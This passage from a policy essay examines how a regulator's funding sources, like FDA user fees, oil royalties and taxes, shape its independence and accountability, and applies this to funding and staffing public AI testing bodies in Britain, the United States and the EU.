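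*Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016), from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents, cites an older precedent for going further, the creation of the Mine Safety and Health Administration. In 1977 Congress moved mine safety enforcement from the Interior Department, which also promoted mining, to the Labor Department.

### How drug companies pay for drug reviews

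Before 1992, companies often waited more than two years for the FDA to decide on a new drug, partly because the agency had too few reviewers. The 1992 Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) let the agency charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. According to Mondaq, Congress intended the fees to supplement taxpayer funding, not replace it, and the FDA agreed in return to meet performance goals.

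In fiscal 2025 the FDA charged companies $4.3 million to apply for approval of a drug that needed clinical data, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. It also charged just over $400,000 a year for an approved product. User fees of all kinds, including those on medical devices and generic drugs, supply about half of the FDA's budget and, in recent years, roughly two thirds of the funding for its work on human drugs.

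The FDA has little financial reason to approve any one drug. A company pays the application fee when it applies, whether or not the drug is approved. The law also sets the total the FDA should raise in fees each year, and the agency adjusts its fees to reach that total, so one refusal barely affects its income. By contrast, a treasury that collects royalties or profit taxes loses money whenever a regulator stops a profitable activity.

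The companies' influence comes mainly from the terms attached to the fees. Every five years, the FDA and the industry negotiate a "commitment letter" that sets out what the agency will do with the money, and Congress then has to renew the law. BIO's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Background* (2026) records six renewals, most recently in 2022. The current law expires in September 2027, and FDA's *PDUFA VIII* notes that the agency will then need new legislation to keep collecting the fees.

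At a March 2026 meeting about money, eight officials met seven industry representatives, including people from the drug companies Vertex, Bayer and Alkermes, according to minutes from the FDA (2026). Patient and consumer groups had separate meetings. In April, officials gave consumer groups an overview of the proposed deal, and the groups raised concerns about public health, transparency and researchers' access to data (separate minutes, FDA, 2026). A half-hour meeting in May confirmed that the negotiations with industry were over (FDA, 2026).

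The public could still comment on the draft after the FDA released it in August, and Congress can change it. But if lawmakers reject the deal, the fees could lapse, and the agency could not pay many of its reviewers. That would hurt the companies too, by slowing approvals. Both sides therefore have strong reasons to agree. Patients who want more safety checks have no such leverage over the agency, because they don't pay its fees.

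The most important terms are the review deadlines. The FDA generally aims to decide 90 percent of standard applications within ten months and 90 percent of priority applications within six. For most entirely new drugs, the review period begins after a 60-day initial check. The agency can meet a deadline by refusing a drug, so the terms require speed rather than approval. Still, the early laws encouraged faster growth in the FDA's capacity to review new drugs than in its capacity to monitor old ones. Until 2002, the agency could not spend these fees on monitoring safety after approval.

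### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, tested whether the deadlines affected safety. They found that after the fee law took effect, the FDA made many more of its approvals in the weeks just before a deadline. They compared new drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at other times.

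| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Maker stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio compares the odds of a problem in two groups. If 2 percent of drugs approved at other times later left the market for safety reasons, a ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 10 percent of the deadline drugs did. The confidence interval is very wide because withdrawals are rare. With the same 2 percent baseline, it runs from about 2.6 to 36 percent.

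FDA staff challenged the results in a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the study. They said the data contained errors and that they found no statistically significant link using the agency's own records. Carpenter and colleagues replied that the link remained after they corrected the data. In 2012 Carpenter and other coauthors again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before deadlines. Records from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines might cut short discussion late in a review.

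Reviewers may also leave difficult drugs until just before the deadline, in which case those drugs would have been riskier anyway. Drugs approved just after a deadline are a useful comparison because they were presumably difficult too. On this evidence, deadlines plausibly harmed some decisions, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Faster decisions also help patients. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that quicker access to drugs under the fee law had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of no more than 56,000 years. A fee system can therefore benefit the public overall even if it leads to some rushed decisions.

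The draft terms for 2028 to 2032 could relieve some of the pressure. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) describes a new option that would let the FDA extend a deadline once. If reviewers can use it freely when a safety question comes up late, they will have less reason to approve a drug before they have an answer. The draft would otherwise keep the existing timelines, which MichBio, a biotechnology industry group, welcomes in *PDUFA VIII*.

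### Designing fees for a regulator

The FDA's fees gave it staff that Congress might never have funded, but they also gave companies a regular chance to bargain over how those staff work. After the 2010 disaster, oil industry groups complained about slow permits and discussed putting more federal money into their regulator, in the same letter that gave the $22 billion figure. An industry that needs permission to operate often wants its regulator to have more staff, at least for issuing permits.

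How a government calculates the fees matters a great deal. Suppose an AI testing agency needs $500 million a year and collects it in fees from five developers with equal sales. The agency then orders one of them to stop selling its models for a year, and the others don't gain its customers.

| How the agency raises its money | Effect of the order on its budget | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage of this year's sales | Falls by $100 million | The agency gains when the industry grows |
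| Fee for each model it approves | Falls if it approves fewer models | The agency gains from saying yes |
| Fixed total, divided by last year's sales | No change this year | Companies lobby to reduce the total |
| General tax revenue | No direct change | Politicians cut the budget |

The fixed total protects the agency best in the year of the order. Developers would owe their share whether or not they sold anything, just as drug companies pay to apply whether or not the FDA approves the drug. An agency funded directly by AI tax receipts would lack this protection.

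A fixed levy would still leave the agency exposed if the companies could bargain over its size and purpose. The National Commission wanted offshore oversight to copy the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which runs almost entirely on fees from the companies it regulates. Congress sets the FCC's budget each year, and the FCC divides the cost among the companies. Companies can still lobby Congress, but they don't negotiate the FCC's performance goals as a condition of paying. Congress could also set the budget for several years at a time, so that one unpopular decision would not immediately put the agency's funding at risk.

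The performance goals need the same protection. If they measure only speed, managers will tend to move staff from safety checks to whatever meets the deadline. Better goals would also count problems discovered after approval and let reviewers pause the review period without first asking the company.

An office separate from enforcement should send the bills and pursue late payers, so that inspectors never have to discuss money with the companies they inspect. Fines should go to the treasury, because an agency that kept them would have a reason to punish too much. But the Minerals Management Service already kept its royalty collectors and its inspectors a thousand miles apart, and that did not give it enough inspectors or the political support to impose rules that companies opposed.

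When an industry has very few companies, its regulator also needs a reserve worth a year's spending. If one of the five developers failed or left the market, each of the other four would owe $125 million instead of $100 million, and they would probably ask the government to cut the agency's budget rather than pay more. The reserve would give the government time to find other money before the agency had to lay off the people who test the remaining models.

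## Oil states and the research on governments that need few taxpayers

Offshore drilling supplied less than 1 percent of US federal revenue. In Kuwait, oil has usually supplied around 90 percent of the government's income, and Kuwaitis pay no tax on their wages. States like Kuwait are the closest existing examples of governments whose revenue barely depends on their people's work. Political scientists have studied them for more than 50 years, mostly to find out whether such governments still answer to their people.

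### Low taxes, public spending and weak tax offices

Mahdavy's original definition of a rentier state covered only countries that regularly receive large rents from abroad. Oil payments were the main example, but he also counted the fees ships paid to use the Suez Canal. Oil money let Iran's government spend heavily without taxing people to pay for it. Because the oil industry employed few Iranians, the rest of the economy could stagnate while the budget grew. Mahdavy worried mainly about development, because officials had little reason to change anything while the money kept arriving.

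Hazem Beblawi, an Egyptian economist, and Giacomo Luciani, an Italian political economist, developed the political side of the theory in *The Rentier State* (1987). In Beblawi's account, a rentier state's rent comes from abroad, the government receives most of it, and only a small part of the population helps to produce it. Luciani defined an "allocation state" as one that gets more than 40 percent of its revenue from oil or other foreign sources and spends a large share of national income. He contrasted it with a "production state", which has to tax its own economy and therefore needs that economy to grow.

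According to the theory, low taxes give people less reason to ask where public money goes. Public spending on government jobs, cheap fuel and free health care gives them something to lose if they oppose the ruler. A government that doesn't need taxes also has little reason to keep good records of what people earn and own, so its tax administration stays weak and it can't quickly replace oil revenue when prices fall. But governments can fix this weakness. Saudi Arabia introduced a 5 percent VAT in 2018 and tripled the rate in 2020, after oil prices collapsed.

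Rulers don't always spend oil money on the public. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received just over $8,000 in resource rents per person between 1995 and 2014, and both had long-ruling autocrats. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who make this comparison, argue that rulers share oil money when they face a credible threat of revolt.

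### Whether oil keeps countries undemocratic

The best-known test of the theory is *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, which the political scientist Michael Ross published in 2001. Ross used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and a scale of democracy from 0 to 10. He found that countries that exported more oil, relative to the size of their economies, had lower scores five years later, after adjusting for income and other differences. A country as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait scored about 1.5 points lower than it otherwise would have, and the pattern also held outside the Middle East.

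Ross found tentative support for the rentier explanation, but also for two others. Oil money can pay for police and soldiers who suppress opposition, and an oil economy may not create the educated urban workforce that tends to demand a say in government. In a 2004 study, he found that countries became more democratic when taxes rose relative to the services people received, but not when taxes rose relative to incomes. This suggests that people object more to getting too little for their taxes than to being taxed.

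Comparing countries with each other can be misleading. Suppose an oil state scored 2 for democracy before it found oil and still scores 2 today, while a country without oil has always scored 9. Comparing the two countries makes oil look very harmful, although the oil state's score never changed. Oil income can also be a result of bad government, because a state that can't collect taxes has more reason to drill.

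In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own pasts. Their data covered up to 168 countries and in some cases went back to 1800, so they could observe many countries before and after oil or minerals became important. They also compared resource-rich countries with resource-poor neighbors, because oil might have stopped a country from democratizing along with the rest of its region. They found that greater reliance on resources did not make countries more authoritarian, and many of their estimates linked it to less authoritarian government.

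Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross reanalyzed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). They agreed that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, but found that oil had clearly hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980. Their explanation is that foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil until the 1970s, when many governments took over the industry, prices soared, and the money started going to the state.

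This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a short period. After 1980, democracy spread through Latin America and eastern Europe, where most countries had little oil, and hardly reached the Middle East, where many had a lot. The effect of oil is therefore hard to separate from everything else that distinguishes the Middle East. If Andersen and Ross are right, however, the effect depends on who collects the profits, so a country could host very profitable AI companies for years without any such effect on its politics, as long as its government collected little of the money.

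### A new property tax in Congo

Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* tested whether taxation itself makes people demand more from a government. Cross-country data can't show this, because countries that tax heavily also differ in many other ways. The study took place in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where the provincial government started its first citywide campaign to collect property tax from ordinary residents in 2016. The government randomly chose which of the city's 356 neighborhoods would get the campaign first. In those neighborhoods, collectors went door to door, registered each owner, wrote a tax number on the house and asked for payment. Elsewhere, owners were supposed to pay at the tax office themselves, and almost nobody did.

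The campaign raised the share of owners who paid from 0.1 percent to 11.6 percent. Weigel then measured whether residents wanted more say in how the government worked. The province invited people from both groups of neighborhoods to town hall meetings with officials, and they could also leave an anonymous evaluation of the government in a locked box downtown. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income, counting transport and lost time.

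The campaign raised the share of people who attended a meeting by 4.5 percentage points, from about 17 percent in the untaxed neighborhoods. It raised the share who submitted an evaluation by 2.4 points, from about 10 percent. The share who did at least one of the two rose by about 5 points, or 31 percent. These measurements came an average of eight months after tax collection, and the effect showed no sign of fading.

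Residents who paid were no more likely to take part than those who didn't. Participation was higher among residents whom collectors had registered but who had not yet paid. At the meetings, many people offered to pay in future if the government did something for them first. One resident complained that erosion threatened the neighborhood and asked, "so why should we pay?" Weigel concludes that the results best fit bargaining, in which people who can refuse to pay use that ability to get something in return. Some evidence also suggests that the campaign made the government look more capable, which would make it seem more worth talking to.

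The experiment measured what residents asked for but not what the government gave them, and its subjects had hardly ever paid taxes. ICTD, a research center on taxation and development, points out that the experiment can't show whether the effect lasts once people get used to paying. With AI, governments would instead come to need less from people who have paid taxes all their lives. Those people already have parties, unions, newspapers and a habit of voting, which might survive long after governments stopped needing their taxes. On the other hand, the new tax brought in only about 5 percent of the province's revenue, so even a small tax can get people involved.

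### A simulated tax in Indonesia

Paler (2012), in *How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior*, compared taxes with windfalls in Blora, a district in Central Java that expected large oil revenues. Canvassers visited 1,863 people in 93 villages at home and paid each about half a day's wage for their time.

People in the windfall group received 10,000 rupiah, about $1, and kept it. The canvasser then laid out another 10,000 rupiah to represent the district's income per person and explained that 8,000 of it came from sources such as oil and central government grants. People in the tax group received 14,000 rupiah but had to hand over 4,000 as a simulated tax, which became part of the 10,000 rupiah representing the district's income. Both groups ended up with the same amount. Half of each group also learned how the district really spent its budget, including that only about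 30 percent went directly to programs and services for citizens.

In the tax group, 81 percent wanted to learn more about how the district spent its money, compared with 76 percent in the windfall group. That difference is about half the size of the gap between people who had finished primary school and people who had not.

Everyone could also return a postcard to say whether they were satisfied with the government or wanted it to do better. This took some effort, since the average person lived a ten-minute walk from the mailbox. The tax had no effect on how many people returned a card, which was 78 or 79 percent in both groups. But it made the cards more critical among people who had not seen the spending figures. Their critical cards outnumbered satisfied ones by 77 percentage points in the tax group and by 71 in the windfall group. Among people who had seen the figures, the tax and windfall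 groups did not differ significantly.

Information raised interest in the budget by 7 or 8 points in both groups, more than the tax did. The published article, *Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler 2013), concludes that people in the windfall group cared just as much about misused money once they knew about it. Researchers who reran the data and code reproduced seven of the eight claims they checked, according to FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in a database of replications. The effects are real but small, and they come from a single visit. The experiment also combined two changes, since the tax group both handed over money and heard that taxes supplied more of the budget.

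An experiment in Uganda supports the idea that losing one's own money matters. Martin had volunteers play a game in which citizens could pay to punish a leader who kept too much of a shared fund. Citizens were 12 percent more willing to punish the leader when the fund came from a tax on money they had earned. In the group with the most experience of paying real taxes, the increase was 30 percent. Martin attributes this to loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than failing to gain it.

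### Oil royalties and property tax in Colombia

The experiments in Congo and Indonesia measured how citizens behaved, while *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance* (Martínez 2016) examines how local governments used their revenue. Colombian municipalities receive both property tax and a share of the royalties on oil from their territory, and both can change for reasons unrelated to a mayor's performance. Property tax revenue jumps when a national agency reassesses local property, on a timetable that mayors can hardly influence. Royalties rise and fall with the world price of oil.

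Martínez compared the effects of property tax and oil royalties on school enrollment, infant deaths, health insurance for poor people and water quality between 2005 and 2011. Extra property tax improved enrollment and water quality and made it more likely that every poor resident had insurance. These effects were at least ten times as large as those of the same amount of royalties, which were close to zero. The comparison should have favored royalties, because the law required municipalities to spend them on these services until they met set targets, while they could spend property tax on almost anything.

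Some of the oil money was probably misused. When royalties rose, a national watchdog became more likely to prosecute mayors and other senior officials, find them guilty and remove them from office. Property tax seemed to have the opposite effect, but that result was not statistically significant. Property tax also seemed to lead to more protests about public services, and royalties to fewer, but that difference was also too uncertain to rely on.

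This is the strongest evidence that the source of revenue changes how a government behaves, because it measures actual services. It is weaker evidence of why, partly because royalties are also less predictable than property tax. Colombian mayors could not run for reelection, so fear of losing the next vote can't be the main explanation, although a mayor may still worry about protests or a later career. Martínez found no sign that royalties produced benefits that took longer to appear, but his data covered only seven years.

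Castaneda studied how a Colombian reform that redistributed royalties among municipalities affected their tax collection. Municipalities that lost royalties collected more tax, though not enough to make up for the loss, while those that gained royalties collected less and ended up with about the same total income as before. *Avoiding a natural resource curse?* (2023) covers 1,078 Colombian municipalities from 2006 to 2017 and finds that well-run administrations kept up their tax collection despite receiving royalties. Tax collection therefore commonly falls when governments receive easy money, but a competent government can avoid the decline.

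### People who care about oil money too

Experiments in Ghana and Uganda cast doubt on the idea that people care more about how governments spend taxes than about how they spend other public money. In *Taxation without representation*, de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues gave large, representative groups in both countries the chance to sign petitions and donate money in support of monitoring how the government spent its revenue. Roughly half did so, whether the money came from taxes, oil or foreign aid. The journal version is titled *Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes* (2019).

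This result is compatible with the one from Kananga because the two experiments tested different things. In Congo, the government tried to tax people who had paid nothing before, while in Ghana and Uganda, people heard about different kinds of money that the government already had. But the result does conflict with the usual rentier argument, which assumes that people care little about government money that didn't come from their taxes.

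One possible reason for the result is that many people in Ghana and Uganda pay VAT without noticing it. *Do Indirect Taxes Bite?* (de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues, 2020) argues that taxes hidden in prices may create much less pressure on a government than taxes people pay directly. This is a drawback of the consumption taxes that Korinek and Lockwood recommend. Printing the tax separately on every receipt, as American shops do with sales tax, might help.

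Another explanation is that people demand good use of any money they consider theirs. In de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues' *Owning It* (2020), volunteers in Uganda played a game in which a leader divided money between himself and a group fund. Citizens who felt that the fund belonged to them were more willing to pay to punish a stingy leader. Telling people that part of the fund was theirs also made them more willing. A survey experiment with a representative sample of Ugandans had similar results, and reminding people that public money is theirs could produce as much pressure over oil and aid money as over taxes. Politicians can also discourage this sense of ownership. Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, has referred to the country's reserves as "my oil."

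Alaska is a rough test of this idea in a rich democracy. The state repealed its income tax in 1980, after oil money began to arrive, and since 1982 it has paid residents a yearly dividend from an investment fund. Alaskans watch the dividend closely. Governor Bill Walker cut it by about half in 2016, became unpopular, and ended his reelection campaign in 2018.

A dividend from AI companies, like the one in Sanders's bill, could therefore keep people interested in public money even if they paid no tax, though they might care most about the size of the check.

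### How Norway handles its oil money

Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains one of the world's most democratic countries. It taxes oil companies' profits at 78 percent, combining the ordinary corporate tax with a special petroleum tax. The state also owns shares in many oil fields and two thirds of the largest company, Equinor. Since 2022, companies have been able to deduct their investments immediately under the special tax, and the state pays them the tax value of any losses. The government therefore shares the costs of failed projects as well as the profits of successful ones.

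Norway's government puts its oil income into a fund that invests only abroad and was worth about $2 trillion in 2025. Under a 2001 rule, the government may spend the fund's expected return, now set at 3 percent a year, and may spend more in bad years and less in good ones. The fund covers roughly a quarter of the state budget. Norwegians pay for most of the rest through ordinary taxes, including a 25 percent VAT, so the government still needs its taxpayers.

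The spending rule also reduces the effect of regulating the industry on the annual budget. If an inspector closes a platform that brings the state $1 billion a year, next year's budget would be $1 billion short without the fund. With the rule in place, the fund ends the year $1 billion smaller than it would have been, and the government can spend about $30 million less each year. The country still loses the money if the oil stays in the ground for good, but the government doesn't have to cut hospital spending because of a safety order.

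In 2004 Norway moved safety regulation out of the agency that manages oil resources and into a new Petroleum Safety Authority, now called the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority. The new regulator reported to the labor ministry rather than the oil ministry. Even so, Norway's auditor general found in 2019 that the regulator's inspections had limited effect in the cases the audit examined, and that the regulator did not always check whether companies had fixed the problems it found.

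Other countries may not get the same results by copying these arrangements. Norway had long had a parliamentary government, competent officials, reliable courts and a free press when companies found large amounts of oil off its coast in 1969. Those institutions shaped its oil policy and can enforce a spending rule that a weaker government would ignore. The United States has similar institutions, but it runs a budget deficit of almost $2 trillion a year. It would in effect have to borrow every dollar it put into an AI fund, so the fund would not give it the same cushion.

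### Two arguments about AI

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the theory to AI in a 2025 series of essays on what they call the "intelligence curse." They argue that governments and companies invest in people both because people bring in money and because people can threaten their power. A government builds schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. If AI does the work, that reason disappears, because the government gets its revenue from AI companies whether or not its citizens are educated.

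Drago and Laine expect AI's effect to be worse than the resource curse. Oil runs out, which gives rulers some reason to develop the rest of the economy, while AI keeps improving. Oil states also need people to run their offices and serve in their armies, and AI could do much of that work. Drago and Laine don't consider the outcome inevitable, because they think strong democratic institutions, like Norway's, can break the link between a government's source of revenue and how it treats people. They have less hope for autocracies, where rulers with AI surveillance and weapons would have less to fear from the kind of revolt that Eibl and Hertog think made some oil states generous.

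Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a broader argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and taxation is only one part of it. They think states have served people reasonably well partly because states needed them as taxpayers, officials, soldiers and willing followers of the law. AI could replace people in each of these roles without anyone planning to take power from them. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI advice and voters found it increasingly hard to understand or change what the government did.

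Kulveit and colleagues also identify a drawback of the obvious remedy, which is to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would solve much of the economic problem, but people would then depend for their living on a government that no longer needed them for revenue. The state, they write, would have "gained economic leverage over humans." This objection applies to nearly every plan for sharing the gains from AI. Giving people shares that they own outright would weaken the objection a little, since a government finds it harder to take away property than to cut a payment.

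Both arguments assume that governments look after people largely because they need the tax revenue those people provide. Retired people are a counterexample. They pay little tax on work and receive a large share of public spending, yet politicians in rich democracies court them because they vote. Drago and Laine could reply that pensioners have allies among workers who expect to retire, and that workers still fund the spending on pensioners. But pensioners show that a group can stay politically powerful for decades after most of its members have stopped working.

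The empirical research supports only part of what these authors predict. Martínez found that tax revenue was much more likely than windfall revenue to improve schools and water, which fits the prediction. But in the experiments, taxes had only modest effects on citizens, and none of the studies followed an established democracy whose tax on work disappeared.

### How AI differs from oil

An oil field can't be moved, so a government can raise its tax on a producing field with little risk of losing it, though companies may invest less in new ones. In the 1970s oil states could go further and take over foreign companies' operations, because the wells remained when the companies left. AI companies can copy a model to another country in hours, book their profits in a subsidiary elsewhere and build their next data center wherever the terms are best. A government that relied on AI revenue would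 usually be in a weaker position than one that relied on oil.

Many oil states also own their oil, so their rulers receive the money directly and don't need to keep private owners happy. In the United States, private investors own the AI companies, and the government would receive its share through taxes or by taking a stake. The government might then listen carefully to a few very large taxpayers rather than be free to ignore everyone.

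A tax on AI profits is also much harder to collect than an oil royalty. Colombia calculates its royalties by multiplying the amount of oil by the world price, the exchange rate and a fixed royalty rate. To tax an AI company, officials have to decide how much of its profit belongs in their country, what its internal transactions are worth and whether its deductions are genuine. A government that relied on such taxes would need a very capable tax authority, which rentier states typically lack. But that authority might employ a few hundred specialists in corporate accounts and gradually lose its records of what everyone else earns and owns. The government would then struggle to return to taxing people if the AI companies left.

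Beblawi and Luciani thought it important that the rent came from abroad, since a ruler who sells oil to foreigners doesn't need prosperous customers at home. Most AI companies still depend on household spending, either directly or through the businesses that buy their services, so a government that taxed them would have a reason to keep household incomes up. It would lose that reason in Korinek and Lockwood's Stage 2, when AI companies would need few human customers.

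The United States is also far from Luciani's threshold. To supply 40 percent of federal revenue through corporate tax, AI companies would need more than $10 trillion of taxable profit a year, about three times what all American corporations earned at home in 2025. Even Ireland gets only about a tenth of its revenue from its three largest corporate taxpayers. For now, these countries risk coming to depend on a few large taxpayers while most people still pay tax, which is a narrower risk than becoming rentier states.

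The right to vote is probably the most important difference. Most of the oil states in the theory were not democracies before the money arrived, so their rulers never had to win back voters who had lost an old bargain over taxes. An American or French government that neglected people without jobs could lose the next election. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that a vote is worth less if the government no longer needs voters for anything else. That is a serious long-run worry, but it depends much more on AI replacing soldiers and officials than on who pays taxes.

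### Answering to citizens and going easy on companies

A government that ignores its people can still be strict with the companies that fund it, and one that responds to voters can still be lenient, especially if the voters want the money. Most of the research concerns only how governments relate to their people.

| Study | Comparison | Whose behavior it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Weigel, Congo | Neighborhoods with and without a tax campaign | Residents |
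| Paler, Indonesia | Simulated tax and windfall | Residents |
| Martínez, Colombia | Property tax and oil royalties | Local governments and officials |
| de la Cuesta and colleagues, Ghana and Uganda | Taxes, oil and aid | Residents |

None of these studies checked whether a government inspected oil companies less often or fined them less when it needed their money more. Even the Colombian prosecutions concerned officials who misused public funds, not officials who were lenient with an oil company. The results therefore can't show that a government funded by AI companies would regulate them weakly. But they suggest this could happen indirectly, because an official who waives a safety test for a large taxpayer is less likely to get into trouble for it if people have stopped watching the government.

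Few governments have depended more on an industry's money than those of Iraq, Venezuela, and Saudi Arabia, yet all three took control of their oil industries from some of the most powerful companies in the world. Iraq nationalized its main oil company in 1972, Venezuela took over its industry in 1976, and Saudi Arabia completed its purchase of Aramco in 1980. They wanted a larger share of the profits, however, so the takeovers are little evidence of how strict they were on safety. Afterward, each government also had to regulate a company it owned.

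These governments could be tough because the oil fields could not be moved. Ireland, whose largest taxpayers can move their profits, fought in court alongside Apple to avoid collecting €13 billion from the company. The comparison is loose, since the countries differ in almost every other way, but it suggests that the effect of depending on a payer varies with how easily that payer can go elsewhere.

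Bargaining over taxes might also help companies more than citizens. In Kananga, people who had not yet paid could demand something in return, but each could withhold only a tiny sum. An AI company that supplied 5 percent of a government's revenue could make the same kind of demand in a private meeting with the finance minister, and might ask for looser safety rules rather than road repairs. No experiment has tested this, but historians use the same reasoning to explain why kings who needed money had to share power with the people who paid it.

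The two problems need different remedies. A visible tax that almost everyone pays, or regularly published figures on how the government spends its money, could keep citizens interested, but neither would reassure a finance minister who fears that a company will leave. A fund with a strict spending rule would reassure the minister more, but would do little to make citizens pay attention.

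## Public bodies that test AI models

A government needs staff who can test AI models to oversee developers well, even if it has secure revenue and attentive voters. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) do this testing for their governments. The European Union's AI Office has a wider role because it also enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

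The US center belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. In the fall of 2026, the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence."

### Britain, the United States and the European Union compared

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the US center's funding at about $15 million this year and the UK institute's at almost six times as much. The $15 million includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives $10 million for the US center and eight times as much for the UK institute. By either account, the UK institute has between $80 million and $90 million a year.

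| | UK institute | US center | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $80–90 million | $10–15 million | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff, plus others | Less than a third of the UK total | More than 125 in 2025, including lawyers and economists |
| Technical pay | About £65,000–145,000 in job advertisements | About $144,000–169,000 for planned posts | EU civil service scales |
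| Computing | Priority access to public supercomputers | Modest equipment budget | Partly through contractors |
| Access before release | Voluntary | Voluntary | Developers must report their most powerful models |
| Power to stop a model | None | None | Can order a model's withdrawal and fine its developer |

The EU has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model through its source code if necessary, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue. But it relies partly on outside specialists, and in 2025 it offered contracts worth about €9 million for technical help with AI safety, on subjects such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The Commission pays these contractors itself, so they don't depend on the developers for their fees.

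### Money, hiring, access and political will

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025. At that rate, the US center's yearly budget would last OpenAI about ten hours, and the UK institute's a little over two days. OpenAI has to build models as well as test them, so a regulator doesn't need to match its spending. But a small budget can make a test misleading, because an AI agent that fails to break into a network with $10 of computing might succeed with $1,000. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that the institute advises interpreting every estimate of a model's cyber risk in light of the test's computing budget.

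The federal government collects $15 million in about a minute and a half. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, thinks the center needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The government collects that much in about ten minutes.

In NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, the Trump administration asks Congress to raise the center's regular funding from $11 million to $27 million and add 34 posts. Just under a third of the increase would go to pay and benefits, and much of the rest to contractors, equipment and utilities. NIST expects the center to publish eight reports on advanced models in 2027 with the extra money and four without it. The center's growth would come at the expense of other research. The same request would cut NIST's quantum research by 32 percent, and the House's draft budget would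 leave NIST's laboratories with 14 percent less than in 2026, according to figures in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026).

Faivre and Cen argue that governments struggle to compete with companies for AI specialists. Most of the technical posts in NIST's request would pay either $143,913 or $169,279, while AI developers often advertise research jobs at more than twice those salaries, before share awards. Britain's pay is not much better, yet UK AISI has over 100 technical staff, with leaders who previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The US center has attracted strong people too. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, used to lead OpenAI's work on model alignment, which aims to make models do what people intend. Low pay probably slows hiring without preventing it. But at the end of September, CAISI's careers page listed six teams, none of which was hiring.

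The US center has better access to models than its budget might suggest. It already had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki's *News-CAISI-Google-Microsoft-xAI-May-2026* (2026). A developer can still refuse access or give testers too little time. Transformer points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents on their newest models in mid-2026 listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US center. The center may have found problems that the companies kept confidential, but the difference is striking because all of these developers are on US territory.

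The center's worst setbacks in 2026 came from its own government. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. In May the Commerce Department removed details of the three new testing agreements from its website, and in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. In an August letter, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) described both directors as ousted and asked the Commerce Department to justify these decisions. The center can't carry out NIST's plan for eight published reports if the White House won't let it publish them.

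In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would work under the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. In an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, critics said the center might alter or withhold findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. Both could happen, since closeness to the president also makes an adviser easier to silence.

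In the United States, a lack of political will limits oversight more than money, hiring or access does. Britain has the specialists but has not given them the power to stop a release. The EU can stop one, but its most likely weakness is a shortage of specialists who can judge when to use that power.

### The June order and the withdrawal of two models

President Trump signed an order on AI and security on June 2, 2026. Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) allows developers to give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also protects military networks, decides which models qualify based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities, so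 a model that was dangerous only in biology might not qualify. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House postponed a signing ceremony in May because of worries about American competitiveness.

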